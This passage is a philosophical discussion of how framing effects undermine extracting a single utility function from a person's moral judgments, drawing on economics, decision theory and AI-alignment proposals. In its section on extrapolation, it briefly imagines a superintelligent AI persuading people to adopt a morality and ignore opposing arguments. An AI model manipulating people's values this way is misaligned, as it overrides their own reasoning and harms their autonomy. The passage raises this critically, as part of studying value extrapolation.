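In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) record the frame separately from the options, so a choice problem is a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame is any observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot. In the main case they study, each frame brings one ranking to mind, and the person picks the top-ranked option.

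Now suppose an observer lists everything the person picks from each set under any frame. Salant and Rubinstein ask when a single ranking, with ties allowed, would explain the whole list. Their condition concerns two overlapping sets, A and B. Suppose the person picks x from A under some frame and y from B under the same or another frame, and y was also in A. Then some frame must lead them to pick x from A and B combined, because x did at least as well as y, and y did at least as well as everything in B.

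A moral example satisfies the condition. Someone has wronged a colleague and can apologize, pay compensation or do nothing. Under one wording they rank apologizing first and compensation second, and under another they reverse the two. Doing nothing comes last under both. A single ranking that ties apologizing with compensation fits both sets of judgments, since the wording only affects which of the two comes first.

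The condition fails for a judge who ranks a lenient sentence above a moderate one and a moderate one above a severe one after reading about the defendant's childhood, but reverses the ranking after reading about the victim's injuries. Given all three sentences, the judge picks the lenient or the severe one, never the moderate one, so a single ranking would have to place one of them above the moderate sentence. But when there are only two options, the judge picks the moderate sentence over the severe one after reading about the childhood, and over the lenient one after reading about the injuries. Salant and Rubinstein make the same point with a person who chooses the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one.

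Meeting the condition may not tell us much. If the right advertisement could make a person choose any option from any set, the ranking that explains their choices ranks all options equally, so someone who could be talked into anything meets the condition. Even a tie in the ranking needn't mean indifference. An official who approves the first acceptable plan on a list could choose any of the acceptable plans, depending on their order, and still think some are much better than others.

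### Changing which reasons are salient

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) explain changes in a person's ranking of options by changes in what the person attends to. Each option has properties, and in any context only some of them are salient, meaning that they motivate the person. The person compares options by their salient properties alone, using a weighing relation that ranks combinations of properties and stays the same in every context.

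Suppose a person's weighing relation ranks helping a stranger above keeping a promise, and both above having no relevant property. The table shows how they would compare Nina's options.

| Salient properties | Staying counts as | Driving counts as | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping only | Helping | Nothing | Staying |
| Promise only | Nothing | Keeping a promise | Driving |
| Both | Helping | Keeping a promise | Staying |

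The words "broke her promise" might move the person from the first row to the second, changing their verdict even though the relative importance of helping and keeping promises stays the same.

Dietrich and List prove that a person's rankings, one for each set of salient properties, fit this pattern if they meet two conditions and the possible sets of salient properties are varied enough. First, the person must be indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, when another property becomes salient, the ranking of any two options that both lack it must stay the same.

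This theory is promising for extraction because it separates a stable part of the person's judgment from a part that varies. We could try to write down the weighing relation and treat salience as a nuisance variable. But we would need separate evidence of what was salient on each occasion, such as the person's account of what they had considered. Without it, we could explain almost any change of verdict by saying that something else had come to mind.

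### When everybody has a utility function

All of these theories fit more behaviour by drawing finer distinctions between options or circumstances. Without a limit on those distinctions, they would fit any behaviour. The earlier circular rule for kidney patients, for example, favoured Ana over Ben, Ben over Carl, and Carl over Ana. We could describe the options as "Ana, when the alternative is Ben", "Ana, when the alternative is Carl", and so on, which gives six options instead of three. If we assign a utility of 1 to each option the rule picks and 0 to each option it rejects, all three choices maximize utility and no longer form a circle.

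The same method works for any behaviour, including choices made by tossing a coin. It produces the rational planner that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, under which nobody ever makes a mistake. If we allow it, we learn nothing about a person by saying they have a utility function, and we can't use it to predict their next choice. We also can't argue from the $10 loss, because we could say that participants simply liked A and D better when the choices came separately.

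Blume and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Their theory can be tested, since people can violate cancellation and an experimenter can check for violations without first deciding what the outcomes are. But the theory constructs the outcomes along with the utilities. They conclude that explaining choices by beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the outcomes.

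One possible justification is a separate measurement. Capraro and Perc give each action a utility made up of two parts:

U(a) = v(money from a) + μP(a)

Here v is the value of the money, P(a) is how right the person thinks the action is, and μ is how much they care about doing what is right. Wording can change P(a). Researchers can measure P(a) by asking people what they think is right, without looking at what they chose. This makes the theory testable, which it would not be if P(a) were set to whatever number fit the choices.

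Describing options just as the person sees them doesn't avoid the problem. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) note in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that a person's way of perceiving an object doesn't have to be objective. But people can perceive a difference, such as a change in a question's typeface, without thinking it matters.

### Broome's limit on what counts as different

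In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, the person must be indifferent between them.

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look circular. Maurice could reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. On Broome's view, this defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about the difference. Caring about it is probably rational if refusing the mountains really is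 cowardly, but Maurice can't use the distinction just to avoid a charge of inconsistency.

A similar question arises in the ultimatum game. Capraro and Perc describe an experiment in which proposers could keep 8 and offer 2 to the other player. Responders accepted this offer more readily when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10 than when it was to split the money equally. The payments are the same, but offering 2 is arguably less fair when an equal split was available. It seems rational to care about that, so under Broome's rule we can count the two offers as different outcomes. The responders then needn't be inconsistent.

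The two descriptions of Nina's act are harder to treat as different outcomes. Whichever sentence we use, the stranger gets the same help and the friend has the same trouble getting to the airport. Nobody seems to have a reason to prefer what the first sentence describes to what the second describes. If so, both sentences describe the same outcome, and a person whose verdict depends on the sentence does violate extensionality.

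Broome's rule therefore gives the requirement content, but applying it takes moral judgment. Somebody has to decide whether it is reasonable to care that a killer uses his hands instead of a trapdoor, or that a bystander who kills one person could have sacrificed himself. Moral philosophers disagree about these questions. If researchers answer them, the extracted utility function will partly reflect the researchers' ethics. If the person answers them, as Tversky and Kahneman's definition suggests, we rely on another of the person's judgments, which may also depend on wording. Andow's experiments give some reason to think that judgments about what is relevant are steadier than overall verdicts, but they used only a few cases.

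Broome argues that the philosophical tradition associated with David Hume undermines itself. In that tradition, reason can criticize a conflict between preferences, but not a preference on its own. If any preference between any two outcomes is acceptable, a person accused of inconsistency can always say that the outcomes were different. A defender could count outcomes as different whenever the person prefers one to the other, but then any choice could again be justified. To call anyone inconsistent, we have to accept that it would be unreasonable to care about some differences, so following Hume doesn't let us avoid moral judgment.

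### Can a framing effect be rational?

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person can value an act differently under two descriptions that they know to be equivalent. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and allies, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter.

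Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical because they form a cycle only if we treat the two descriptions as one option. He thinks they can be rational because each frame brings out reasons and emotions that the other obscures. Agamemnon would understand his situation less well if he considered only one frame. Bermúdez means this defence for complex choices in which important values conflict, and it doesn't excuse every change of mind caused by new wording.

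Critics can reply that Agamemnon has conflicting reasons rather than conflicting preferences. He can consistently believe that the killing is good in one way and terrible in another, but a preference between options is supposed to take all of these reasons into account. He also has to either kill his daughter or send the fleet home. If he prefers the killing under one description and sending the fleet home under another, his preferences don't settle which to do. If he acts on whichever description he has in mind at the time, he may make a series of choices he later regrets, like the people who chose A and D.

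Bermúdez makes a good case for considering a hard choice under several frames, but not for keeping two valuations afterwards. In Dietrich and List's theory, both properties are salient once someone has considered both frames. The weighing relation then gives a single answer unless it leaves the two unranked, in which case the person's preferences are incomplete. We could represent Agamemnon by two utility functions, one ranking the sacrifice above refusing and the other ranking it below, and attribute a preference to him only where they agree. This would represent his uncertainty more faithfully than one function that assigns two different numbers to the same killing.

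### No reasoner can recognize every equivalent description

Even a person who accepted extensionality and tried hard to respect it would sometimes fail, because it can be difficult to tell that two descriptions are equivalent. Consider two rules for drivers who pass an accident:

- Stop if somebody is injured and nobody else can help, or if you are a doctor.
- Stop unless nobody is injured and you aren't a doctor, or somebody else can help and you aren't a doctor.

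These rules require the same thing in every case, but most people would have to work that out. The pair has the same logical form as an example from Blume and colleagues. With three facts, we can check all eight combinations by hand. Each additional fact doubles the number, so 30 facts give more than a billion combinations. Shortcuts exist for many rules, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all of them. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, because it would also quickly solve many other problems that seem to require exhaustive search.

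First-order logic is a richer language that adds words such as "every" and "some", along with relations between things, such as "promised" or "harmed". No program can always decide whether two sentences in this language are equivalent. This follows from what Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no program can decide in every case whether a sentence in first-order logic is logically true.

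This doesn't quite prove that every reasoner violates extensionality, because a program that gave every option a utility of zero would satisfy it without recognizing any equivalences. But a stronger argument applies when the options are arbitrary computer programs. Suppose we are evaluating instructions for a machine that manages a charity's money, and we don't mind delays. The first instruction is "donate $100". The second is "run program M and, once it finishes, donate $100". If M finishes, the two instructions have the same result. If M runs forever, a machine following the second instruction never donates anything.

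Suppose that a utility program always gives equal numbers to instructions with the same result, and a higher number to donating than to never donating. We could then find out whether M ever finishes by comparing the program's numbers for the two instructions. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M. So a program that evaluates every possible instruction and ranks donating above never donating must sometimes give different utilities to instructions with the same result. If a person's evaluation procedure is a program, as Yudkowsky assumes in his proposal, it has the same limitation.

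People never encounter most of these instructions, and the ones they do encounter are usually short. Blume and colleagues therefore restrict their theory to a finite list of tests and allow a person to imagine states in which a statement and its negation are both true. Their theorems still hold. Someone who misses a logical equivalence can count as maximizing expected utility, but some of the states they are maximizing over couldn't exist.

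Another approach is to convert every description into a standard form before evaluating it. Tversky and Kahneman call this a canonical representation and compare it to vision, in which a white circle still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. People don't do this automatically when they choose, but a researcher can do it for them. The studies of kidney allocation reduced each patient to a few numbers, so any two descriptions with the same numbers got the same utility. This guarantees extensionality, but only by ignoring everything else about the patient. No program could compute a standard form for every sentence of a rich language, because we could then tell whether any two sentences were equivalent by comparing their standard forms, and no program can decide that in every case. Anyone who wants to extract an extensional utility function from a person must therefore limit the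 vocabulary, which means deciding which facts about an act can matter morally.

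## Can the effects of framing be removed to find what a person really thinks?

A restricted vocabulary would give Nina's act a single description, but we still wouldn't know which of the person's two verdicts to attach to it. There are at least four ways to deal with the conflict. We could keep only the judgments that never change, or correct for whatever error we think caused the change. We could also ask the person which of their reactions they endorse, or show them both wordings and let them revise their verdicts.

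### Keeping only what never changes

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define a ranking using only a person's choices. They record each choice with its "ancillary conditions", their name for what Salant and Rubinstein call the frame. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

To apply this, we first discard choices that are clearly mistaken. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over mince pies because she doesn't know they are meat-free. We then compare each pair of options across the remaining choices. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever the cafeteria displays it, we rank the other snacks above it. If they take chocolate or a banana depending on which is in front,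 we leave those two unranked.

Suppose Nina had a third option, to stay with the stranger and order her friend a taxi. The table shows how one imaginary person ranks "taxi", "stay" (without ordering a taxi) and "drive" after reading each of four descriptions of the same situation. The last column shows which pairs are still ranked once we include that description and all those above it.

| The description emphasizes | Ranking | Pairs still ranked |
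|---|---|---|
| The stranger's injuries | Taxi, stay, drive | All three |
| The broken promise | Taxi, drive, stay | Taxi over stay, taxi over drive |
| Paying a driver to keep her promise for her | Drive, taxi, stay | Taxi over stay |
| Using her phone while the stranger bled | Stay, taxi, drive | None |

Adding a description can only remove pairs from the ranking. After three descriptions, the taxi ranks above staying, and driving is unranked against both. No single utility function represents this exactly. If unranked options got equal numbers, driving would have to equal both the taxi and staying, but the taxi must have a higher number than staying. A function could put the taxi above staying, but it would also compare each of them with driving, which the person's judgments don't support.

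Bernheim and Rangel prove that if each frame has its own utility function, and every set of options can appear in every frame, then x is unambiguously chosen over y exactly when all the functions rank x above y. The result is a partial ordering, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs out. Without those conditions, even transitivity can fail. Suppose somebody picks a from a and b, b from b and c, c from a and c, and a from all three. Then a beats b and b beats c, but a doesn't beat c, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. The ranking still never goes in a circle. If the person chose an option from a set, the ranking never places it below another option in that set, and no other rule with this property ranks more pairs.

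The main objection is that very little may be left once the effects of framing are removed. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if we included every conceivable situation, people's choices might be too inconsistent to be a useful guide. Random error makes this worse. If each answer has an 8 per cent chance of departing from a fixed verdict, as in the earlier calculation, someone who firmly prefers x to y will still pick y at least once in ten questions 57 per cent of the time. We could require x to win in most frames instead of all of them, but then preferences can again run in a circle. If three frames rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in two frames out of three.

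We also have to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest one test, which is to imagine somebody else making the choice on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person chose would no longer apply, so it is an ancillary condition. The test works less well for choices about killing, because someone may reasonably care whether they or another person pulls the lever, and the test would leave that out of the option.

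### Estimating preferences from group data

Most wording experiments show each person only one frame, so we can't tell whose judgment would have been different under another. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what we can still learn from such data. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, and 40 per cent of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65 per cent when they have to opt out.

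Forty per cent of customers therefore share their data even when the default is not to, and 35 per cent refuse even when the default is to share. If these people would make the same choice under either default, 75 per cent of customers choose consistently and the other 25 per cent follow the default. Of the consistent customers, about 53 per cent (40/75) prefer to share.

The calculation relies on four assumptions:

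- The frame doesn't change what people actually prefer.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

The last assumption, that nobody moves against the trend, also underlies Population 1 in the earlier table of wording effects. It can fail for moral judgments, as it did when replacing "you" with "Jim" shifted the judgments of philosophers and other people in opposite directions. If it fails, the estimate for the consistent group is too close to 50 per cent.

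The people who follow the frame are harder to study. They might all want to share their data or all want to keep it private, so between 40 and 65 per cent of the whole population could prefer sharing. Goldin and Reck try to narrow such ranges using records from a company that changed its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under opt-in and 85.9 per cent under opt-out. By the same calculation, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of these preferred to enrol.

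If consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and income have the same preferences, about 71 per cent of the inconsistent ones preferred to enrol. If employees instead follow the default because they have little to gain from choosing, the estimate falls to 56 per cent. To decide between these estimates, we would need evidence about why people follow the default.

Goldin and Reck suggest getting such evidence by changing something that affects people's consistency but not their preferences, such as time pressure. Suppose removing time pressure raised the number of consistent internet customers from 75 to 95 out of every 100. If 5 of the extra 20 shared their data and 15 refused, only a quarter of the newly consistent customers would prefer sharing, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent all along. A similar experiment on moral judgment would need a change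 that makes people more consistent, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effect of order on philosophers.

For our purposes, the method's greatest limitation is that it describes groups. We might learn from it that 71 per cent of people like Nina's judge would approve of her, but not whether this judge does. It also assumes that people whose answers change with the frame have an underlying preference. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who doubts this should draw conclusions only about people who answer consistently. Even those people may be wrong, because the method detects only errors that the frame causes.

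### Correcting for error

Many behavioural economists treat framing effects as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Typically, a researcher fits a model that separates the person's values from their biases, then calculates what the person would choose based on the values alone.

Thoma describes how Han Bleichrodt and colleagues fit people's choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains and people give distorted weights to probabilities. They then remove both features and use what is left to calculate expected utilities. In the disease problem, this would stop "400 people will die" from counting for more than "200 people will be saved". If the person valued each life equally, the safe programme and the gamble would have the same expected utility.

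It is hard to decide which parts of the model are biases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students priced a coffee mug. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who already had one and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. If we treat the extra weight of losses as an error, the mug is worth about $3.12 to them. But people may notice what a mug is worth to them only when they are about to lose it. Infante and colleagues agree that the difference seems irrational, but point out that this doesn't show which price is irrational.

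Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences that don't depend on context, and the shell distorts them. Economists who use the method don't believe this literally, but it works only if people would have such preferences once their errors were removed. Infante and colleagues find no psychological theory that supports this assumption.

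The main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. An imagined SuperReasoner is just like Joe but has full information, complete attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how the fruit would benefit his health. He still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and there may be no correct way to do so. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he can follow Joe's inclination toward whichever item is more prominent without any error of reasoning.

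Hausman replied that we can often identify a person's purified preferences without an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and regrets his sugar binges, this is evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues responded by supposing that Joe also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. To treat only the first regret as authoritative, we have to assume that Joe reasons correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria.

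Some defenders define a person's purified preferences as those the person would have if we made their attitudes coherent while changing as little as possible. This definition requires no claims about hidden reasoning or an inner agent, but there may be more than one smallest change. We could make Nina's judge coherent by reversing either the approval or the condemnation, and neither change is obviously smaller.

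Thoma sees problems with two ways of understanding purified preferences. If they already exist in the person, then everyone with inconsistent preferences must be acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible. If they are the preferences the person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what the person cares about now. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't make reading pointless for them today. Thoma thinks the most plausible solution is to start from the person's present concerns and ask where faultless reasoning would lead. She also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach withstands the inner-agent criticism because it doesn't have to rank every pair of options.

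The criticism defeats the assumption that every framing effect hides a correct answer, but we can still correct particular mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity. Likewise, if somebody condemned Nina because they thought the stranger was uninjured, we could correct the factual error and ask again. Both corrections use a standard that doesn't depend on the disputed judgment. We have no such standard when someone knows all the facts and weighs them differently under different wordings.

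### Using preferences about preferences

The person might supply the standard themselves. Many people have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as "I let emotive words influence me too much". Stuart Armstrong gave meta-preferences a central role in his 2019 research agenda for synthesizing a person's preferences into a utility function. He and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't identify a person's values.

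Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make within their own mental models. A person imagines two situations that differ in a few respects, leaves everything else in the background, and judges one of them better. For example, they might picture a friend waiting at the roadside with a suitcase and judge this worse than the friend being picked up on time. We could find more of these preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions, provided the questions don't change the person's values much. Each preference is weighted by how strongly the person holds it, and meta-preferences, which are preferences about other preferences, raise or lower those weights. We then put the preferences on a common scale and combine them into one utility function.

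Suppose the judge's partial preferences add 5 to the utility of Nina's act for helping the stranger and subtract 6 for breaking the promise. The total is −1, so the function classes her act as wrong. The table shows how the total would change under two possible meta-preferences, each of which halves the weight of one consideration.

| Meta-preference | Helping | Broken promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
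| None | +5 | −6 | −1 |
| "The word 'promise' affects me too much" | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| "I favour whoever is in front of me" | +2.5 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Both | +2.5 | −3 | −0.5 |

The designer has to decide that a meta-preference halves a weight, rather than removing it or subtracting a fixed amount. Removing both considerations would give zero and leave Nina's two options tied. The designer also has to choose the common scale and when to apply it. If every consideration were rescaled to the same maximum after the meta-preferences were applied, the halving would have no effect. Finally, the designer could either add the considerations together, so that a strong one can outweigh several weak ones, or protect whichever one is least satisfied.

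Armstrong accepted that many of these choices have no single correct answer. He wanted an adequate utility function that avoided disastrous results, not the one true function hidden in a person's brain, so his proposal doesn't depend on an inner rational agent. But two reasonable designers could start with the same person and reach opposite verdicts on Nina.

Meta-preferences can also depend on framing. Infante and colleagues consider asking Joe which context best represents his true self, and reply that his idea of his true self probably varies with context too. Nina's judge might distrust their reaction to the word "promise" after reading about the injured stranger, but distrust their sympathy for the stranger after reading about the friend left at the roadside. The first meta-preference would give a total of +2 and the second −3.5.

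We could tell the person about this and ask how they want to resolve it. Their answer would be a preference about their meta-preferences. Asking may help if they have a settled view at that level, such as that nobody should change their mind about an act because of one emotive word. But many people have probably never thought about the question, so their answer may depend on how we ask it.

### Showing people both wordings

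We could instead show the person both descriptions of Nina, explain that they refer to the same act, and let the person decide what to change. Philosophers have long recommended a similar method for resolving conflicts among moral beliefs, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. They might give up a principle because it has a terrible implication, or a judgment because no acceptable principle supports it.

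Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a formal model of this process in 2021. A person has commitments, which are sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of arguments determines which sentences support or contradict each other. If C₀ is the person's initial set of commitments, the model gives any later commitments C and theory T a score:

Z = α₁ × account(C, T) + α₂ × systematicity(T) + α₃ × faithfulness(C, C₀)

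Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of their original commitments. The α's are weights. The process alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and choosing the best commitments given that theory, until neither changes.

A simplified example shows how wording can influence the result. Suppose someone considers only two principles, "save the greater number" and "never kill an innocent person". They approve of pulling the lever in the switch case and condemn the push in the footbridge case, but their verdict on the loop case depends on its wording.

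If the wording leads them to approve in the loop case, the first principle fits two of their three verdicts and the second fits only one. They adopt the first principle and, if fit matters more than faithfulness, come to approve of the push as well. If the wording leads them to condemn in the loop case, the second principle fits better, and they end up condemning the lever. One change of wording produces opposite final verdicts on all three cases. A subtler principle might preserve more of the original verdicts, so the example exaggerates the risk, but the person would reach a stable and coherent view with either wording.

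In computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, Beisbart and colleagues found that the process can reach well-balanced states, but that different initial commitments can lead to different ones. Even the same starting point can have several end points, because the model picks at random when two theories or sets of commitments score equally well. In 2023, Andreas Freivogel used the model to study whether people with different views would converge. The process didn't lead to a unique result, but it did increase agreement. Reflective equilibrium may therefore remove some, but not all, of the differences caused by framing. Real people may revise their views differently from these simulated reasoners.

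Experiments suggest that people often become more consistent when they are shown their inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants who could revise their answers eliminated nearly half of the gaps between their ratings.

Economists have tried this with choices between gambles. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many people changed their choices to comply. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball showed 596 students the inconsistencies in their hypothetical retirement investments. The students' revised choices were more consistent with nearly all of the conditions for expected utility. Choices about money may be easier to revise than moral judgments, since people often want the same thing from every gamble.

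A person can give consistent answers and still be influenced by the wording. Someone who rates an act 2 under one description and 5 under another can become consistent by settling on 2, 5 or anything in between. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible to framing as others when they saw only one frame. They were more consistent than others when they saw both, perhaps because they repeated their first answer. Goldin and Reck cite this study when they warn that the order of the frames can also affect people's choices.

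We could test whether the order of the wordings affects people's final verdicts by randomizing which one they read first. After everyone had seen both and revised their answers, we would compare the two groups' verdicts. If the groups agreed on average, the first wording would have no detectable overall influence, although opposite effects on different people could cancel out. If the groups differed, many people would have become consistent by settling on different answers depending on which wording they read first. An experimenter who measured only the gap between each person's answers to the two wordings would miss this difference.

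### When someone stands by both judgments

Suppose Nina's judge has read both descriptions, agrees that they refer to the same act, and has had plenty of time to think. The judge still approves of the act under one description and condemns it under the other, says that each verdict expresses something important, and refuses to give up either.

Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves staying and driving unranked. It can still rank other options if the judge has clear preferences about them, but it yields no verdict on Nina. Goldin and Reck's method puts the judge in the inconsistent group and can at most estimate what similar people prefer. That estimate might be a sensible basis for public policy, but it would be strange to tell the judge that they approve of Nina because 71 per cent of similar people do.

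Preference purification depends on finding a mistake. If the judge has misunderstood a fact, we can correct the misunderstanding and ask again. If not, a researcher who insists on a single answer has to decide which verdict is the mistake, although the judge has already denied that either one is. Reflective equilibrium can't endorse both verdicts either, because no consistent theory accounts for them. In the formal model, the judge could keep both if faithfulness had enough weight, but the process would then end without full agreement between their commitments and theory.

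Only Armstrong's synthesis is designed to return a number anyway. With the weights in the table and both meta-preferences, the utility function gives a total of −0.5, a mild verdict against Nina. Halving the promise's weight once more would raise it to +1. The judge has said nothing that favours one result over the other, so the verdict depends on the designer's weighting rule.

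## Would hearing all the arguments lead a person to one set of values?

Nina's judge may stand by both verdicts only because they haven't heard the argument that would change their mind. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since it treats a person's present values as an approximation to those they would hold after hearing every argument. If hearing all the arguments led the judge to one verdict, nobody would have to choose a weighting rule for them. But the toy program ended up with different values when it was given the same two arguments in a different order, and the order may affect people's values too.

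### The objection from 2008

In a 2008 comment on *The Meaning of Right*, Marcello saw no reason to expect the extrapolation to be coherent, even for one person. The order in which someone heard the arguments, or their mood, could influence which ones they came to trust. He asked what we should do if there were several "basins of attraction", or none. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place, as rain falling anywhere in a valley drains into the same lake. If there were several basins, a small early difference could lead a person to a different set of values, and if there were none, their values might never settle.

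Marcello also doubted that anyone could predict the result without making moral judgments. He suggested that when a person faces a dilemma, parts of their brain compete to determine the answer, and which part prevails might depend on whether the person has just had coffee. An exact simulation would show which part prevailed on that occasion, but not whether the resulting answer reflected the person's values.

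Yudkowsky's account can partly deal with the influence of coffee. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he imagines a man, Bob, who considers some influences on his moral views valid and others invalid. Bob grew up Christian and now rejects that influence, but he hasn't noticed that it still distorts how he weighs the considerations for and against abortion. His verdict therefore differs from the one that the considerations he approves of would support. Most people would reject the influence of coffee too, so we could ask what they would conclude without it. The influence of order is harder to remove, because a person has to hear the arguments in some order and may have no view about which order is right.

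Wei Dai, another commenter, took the objection further. He asked what fraction of possible computations give the same final answer whatever the order of their inputs, and why anyone should think human morality is one of them. He then imagined a superintelligent AI trying to convince someone to adopt a particular morality and stop listening to arguments against it. If the AI could do this with one morality for one person and a different morality for another, people's final values would depend on who reached them first.

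Yudkowsky replied to a similar worry by saying that extrapolation has to mean something more robust than whatever a superintelligence could convince a person of. This seems right, but it requires a rule for separating arguments from manipulation, and the AI may exploit the person's own sense of what counts as a good argument.

Somebody also asked Wei Dai whether most orders of hearing the arguments might still lead to a few clusters of values. He answered that they might, but that the clusters could be morally irrelevant. Human minds didn't evolve to hear every possible moral argument, so the values most orders lead to could be an accident. He asked whether an AI should go ahead with voluntary human extinction if most orders led people to favor it.

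### When every path leads to the same place

Mathematicians have worked out when the order of steps in a procedure makes no difference to where it ends. Suppose that a person's state includes their current values and anything else that affects how they respond to the next argument. Each argument either moves them to a new state or leaves them where they are. They will reach the same end point by every path if and only if two conditions hold:

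- Termination: every path eventually reaches a state that no further argument changes.
- Confluence: whenever two paths from the same starting state diverge, further arguments can bring them together again.

These conditions are sufficient. Suppose two paths ended in different states. By confluence, further arguments could bring them to the same state. But no argument changes an end point, so the two states must already be the same. The conditions are also necessary. If every path leads to the same end point, then every path terminates and any two paths meet at that end point.

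The toy program terminates if it applies each argument once, but it isn't confluent. It ends with weights of 6 and 2 or 6 and 3, depending on the order of the arguments, and no arguments remain that could make the two results match. The repaired version, which applies argument A again after every later argument, is confluent because both orders end at 6 and 3.

If every argument adds a fixed amount to a weight, the total is the same in any order. Order can matter when the effect of an argument depends on what the person has already heard. For example, a convincing argument for distrusting emotional appeals would weaken every emotional appeal the person heard afterward, but it might not undo the effect of earlier ones. Wei Dai's AI is an extreme case, because a person who stops listening to opposing arguments has reached an end point. If the AI could bring the same person to an end point with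 either of two moralities, that person's reasoning wouldn't be confluent.

Termination can fail even when further arguments can always bring two diverging paths back together. Suppose one argument always persuades someone that eating meat is wrong, and another always persuades them that it is acceptable. Hearing the same argument would bring any two paths together, but the other argument could then change the person's mind again. They therefore have no values "after hearing all the arguments", however many times they hear both.

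We might hope to test confluence one step at a time, by checking that whenever two arguments move a person in different directions, later arguments can remove the difference. In 1942 the mathematician Max Newman proved that this is enough if every path ends. It isn't enough if some paths go on forever. Consider someone who wavers about war:

| Current view | Possible next views |
|---|---|
| Leans toward pacifism | Settled pacifist, or leans toward accepting some wars |
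| Leans toward accepting some wars | Settled defender of some wars, or leans toward pacifism |
| Settled on either view | No change |

A person who leans toward pacifism might settle on it or start leaning against it. If they start leaning against it, they can still swing back and settle on pacifism, so both paths can end in the same view. The same is true of someone who leans against pacifism. Every single step therefore passes the test, but the person can still end up permanently on either side.

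Short tests may therefore provide little evidence about long reflection. One commenter on *The Meaning of Right* made the related point that the extrapolations people have imagined all involve fairly short chains of reasoning, so our sense that extrapolations stabilize may not apply to much longer chains.

### What arguments do to people in experiments

Most experiments on order effects vary the order of cases, not arguments. A few studies have tested whether moral arguments change people's minds at all, with mixed results.

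Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel reported in 2015 that a single counterexample can weaken a moral belief. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then judged a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people reject what it requires. Their belief in the principle weakened, and the change lasted several hours. This is some evidence that a case can work as an argument, by changing a general belief as well as a verdict. But several hours is a short time, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have changed their minds as much if they had first heard a good defence of the principle.

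Matthew Stanley and colleagues had less success changing minds in 2018. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. They were more likely to switch after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first answer whichever reasons they read. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a person can become less confident of a principle without changing their choice in a particular case.

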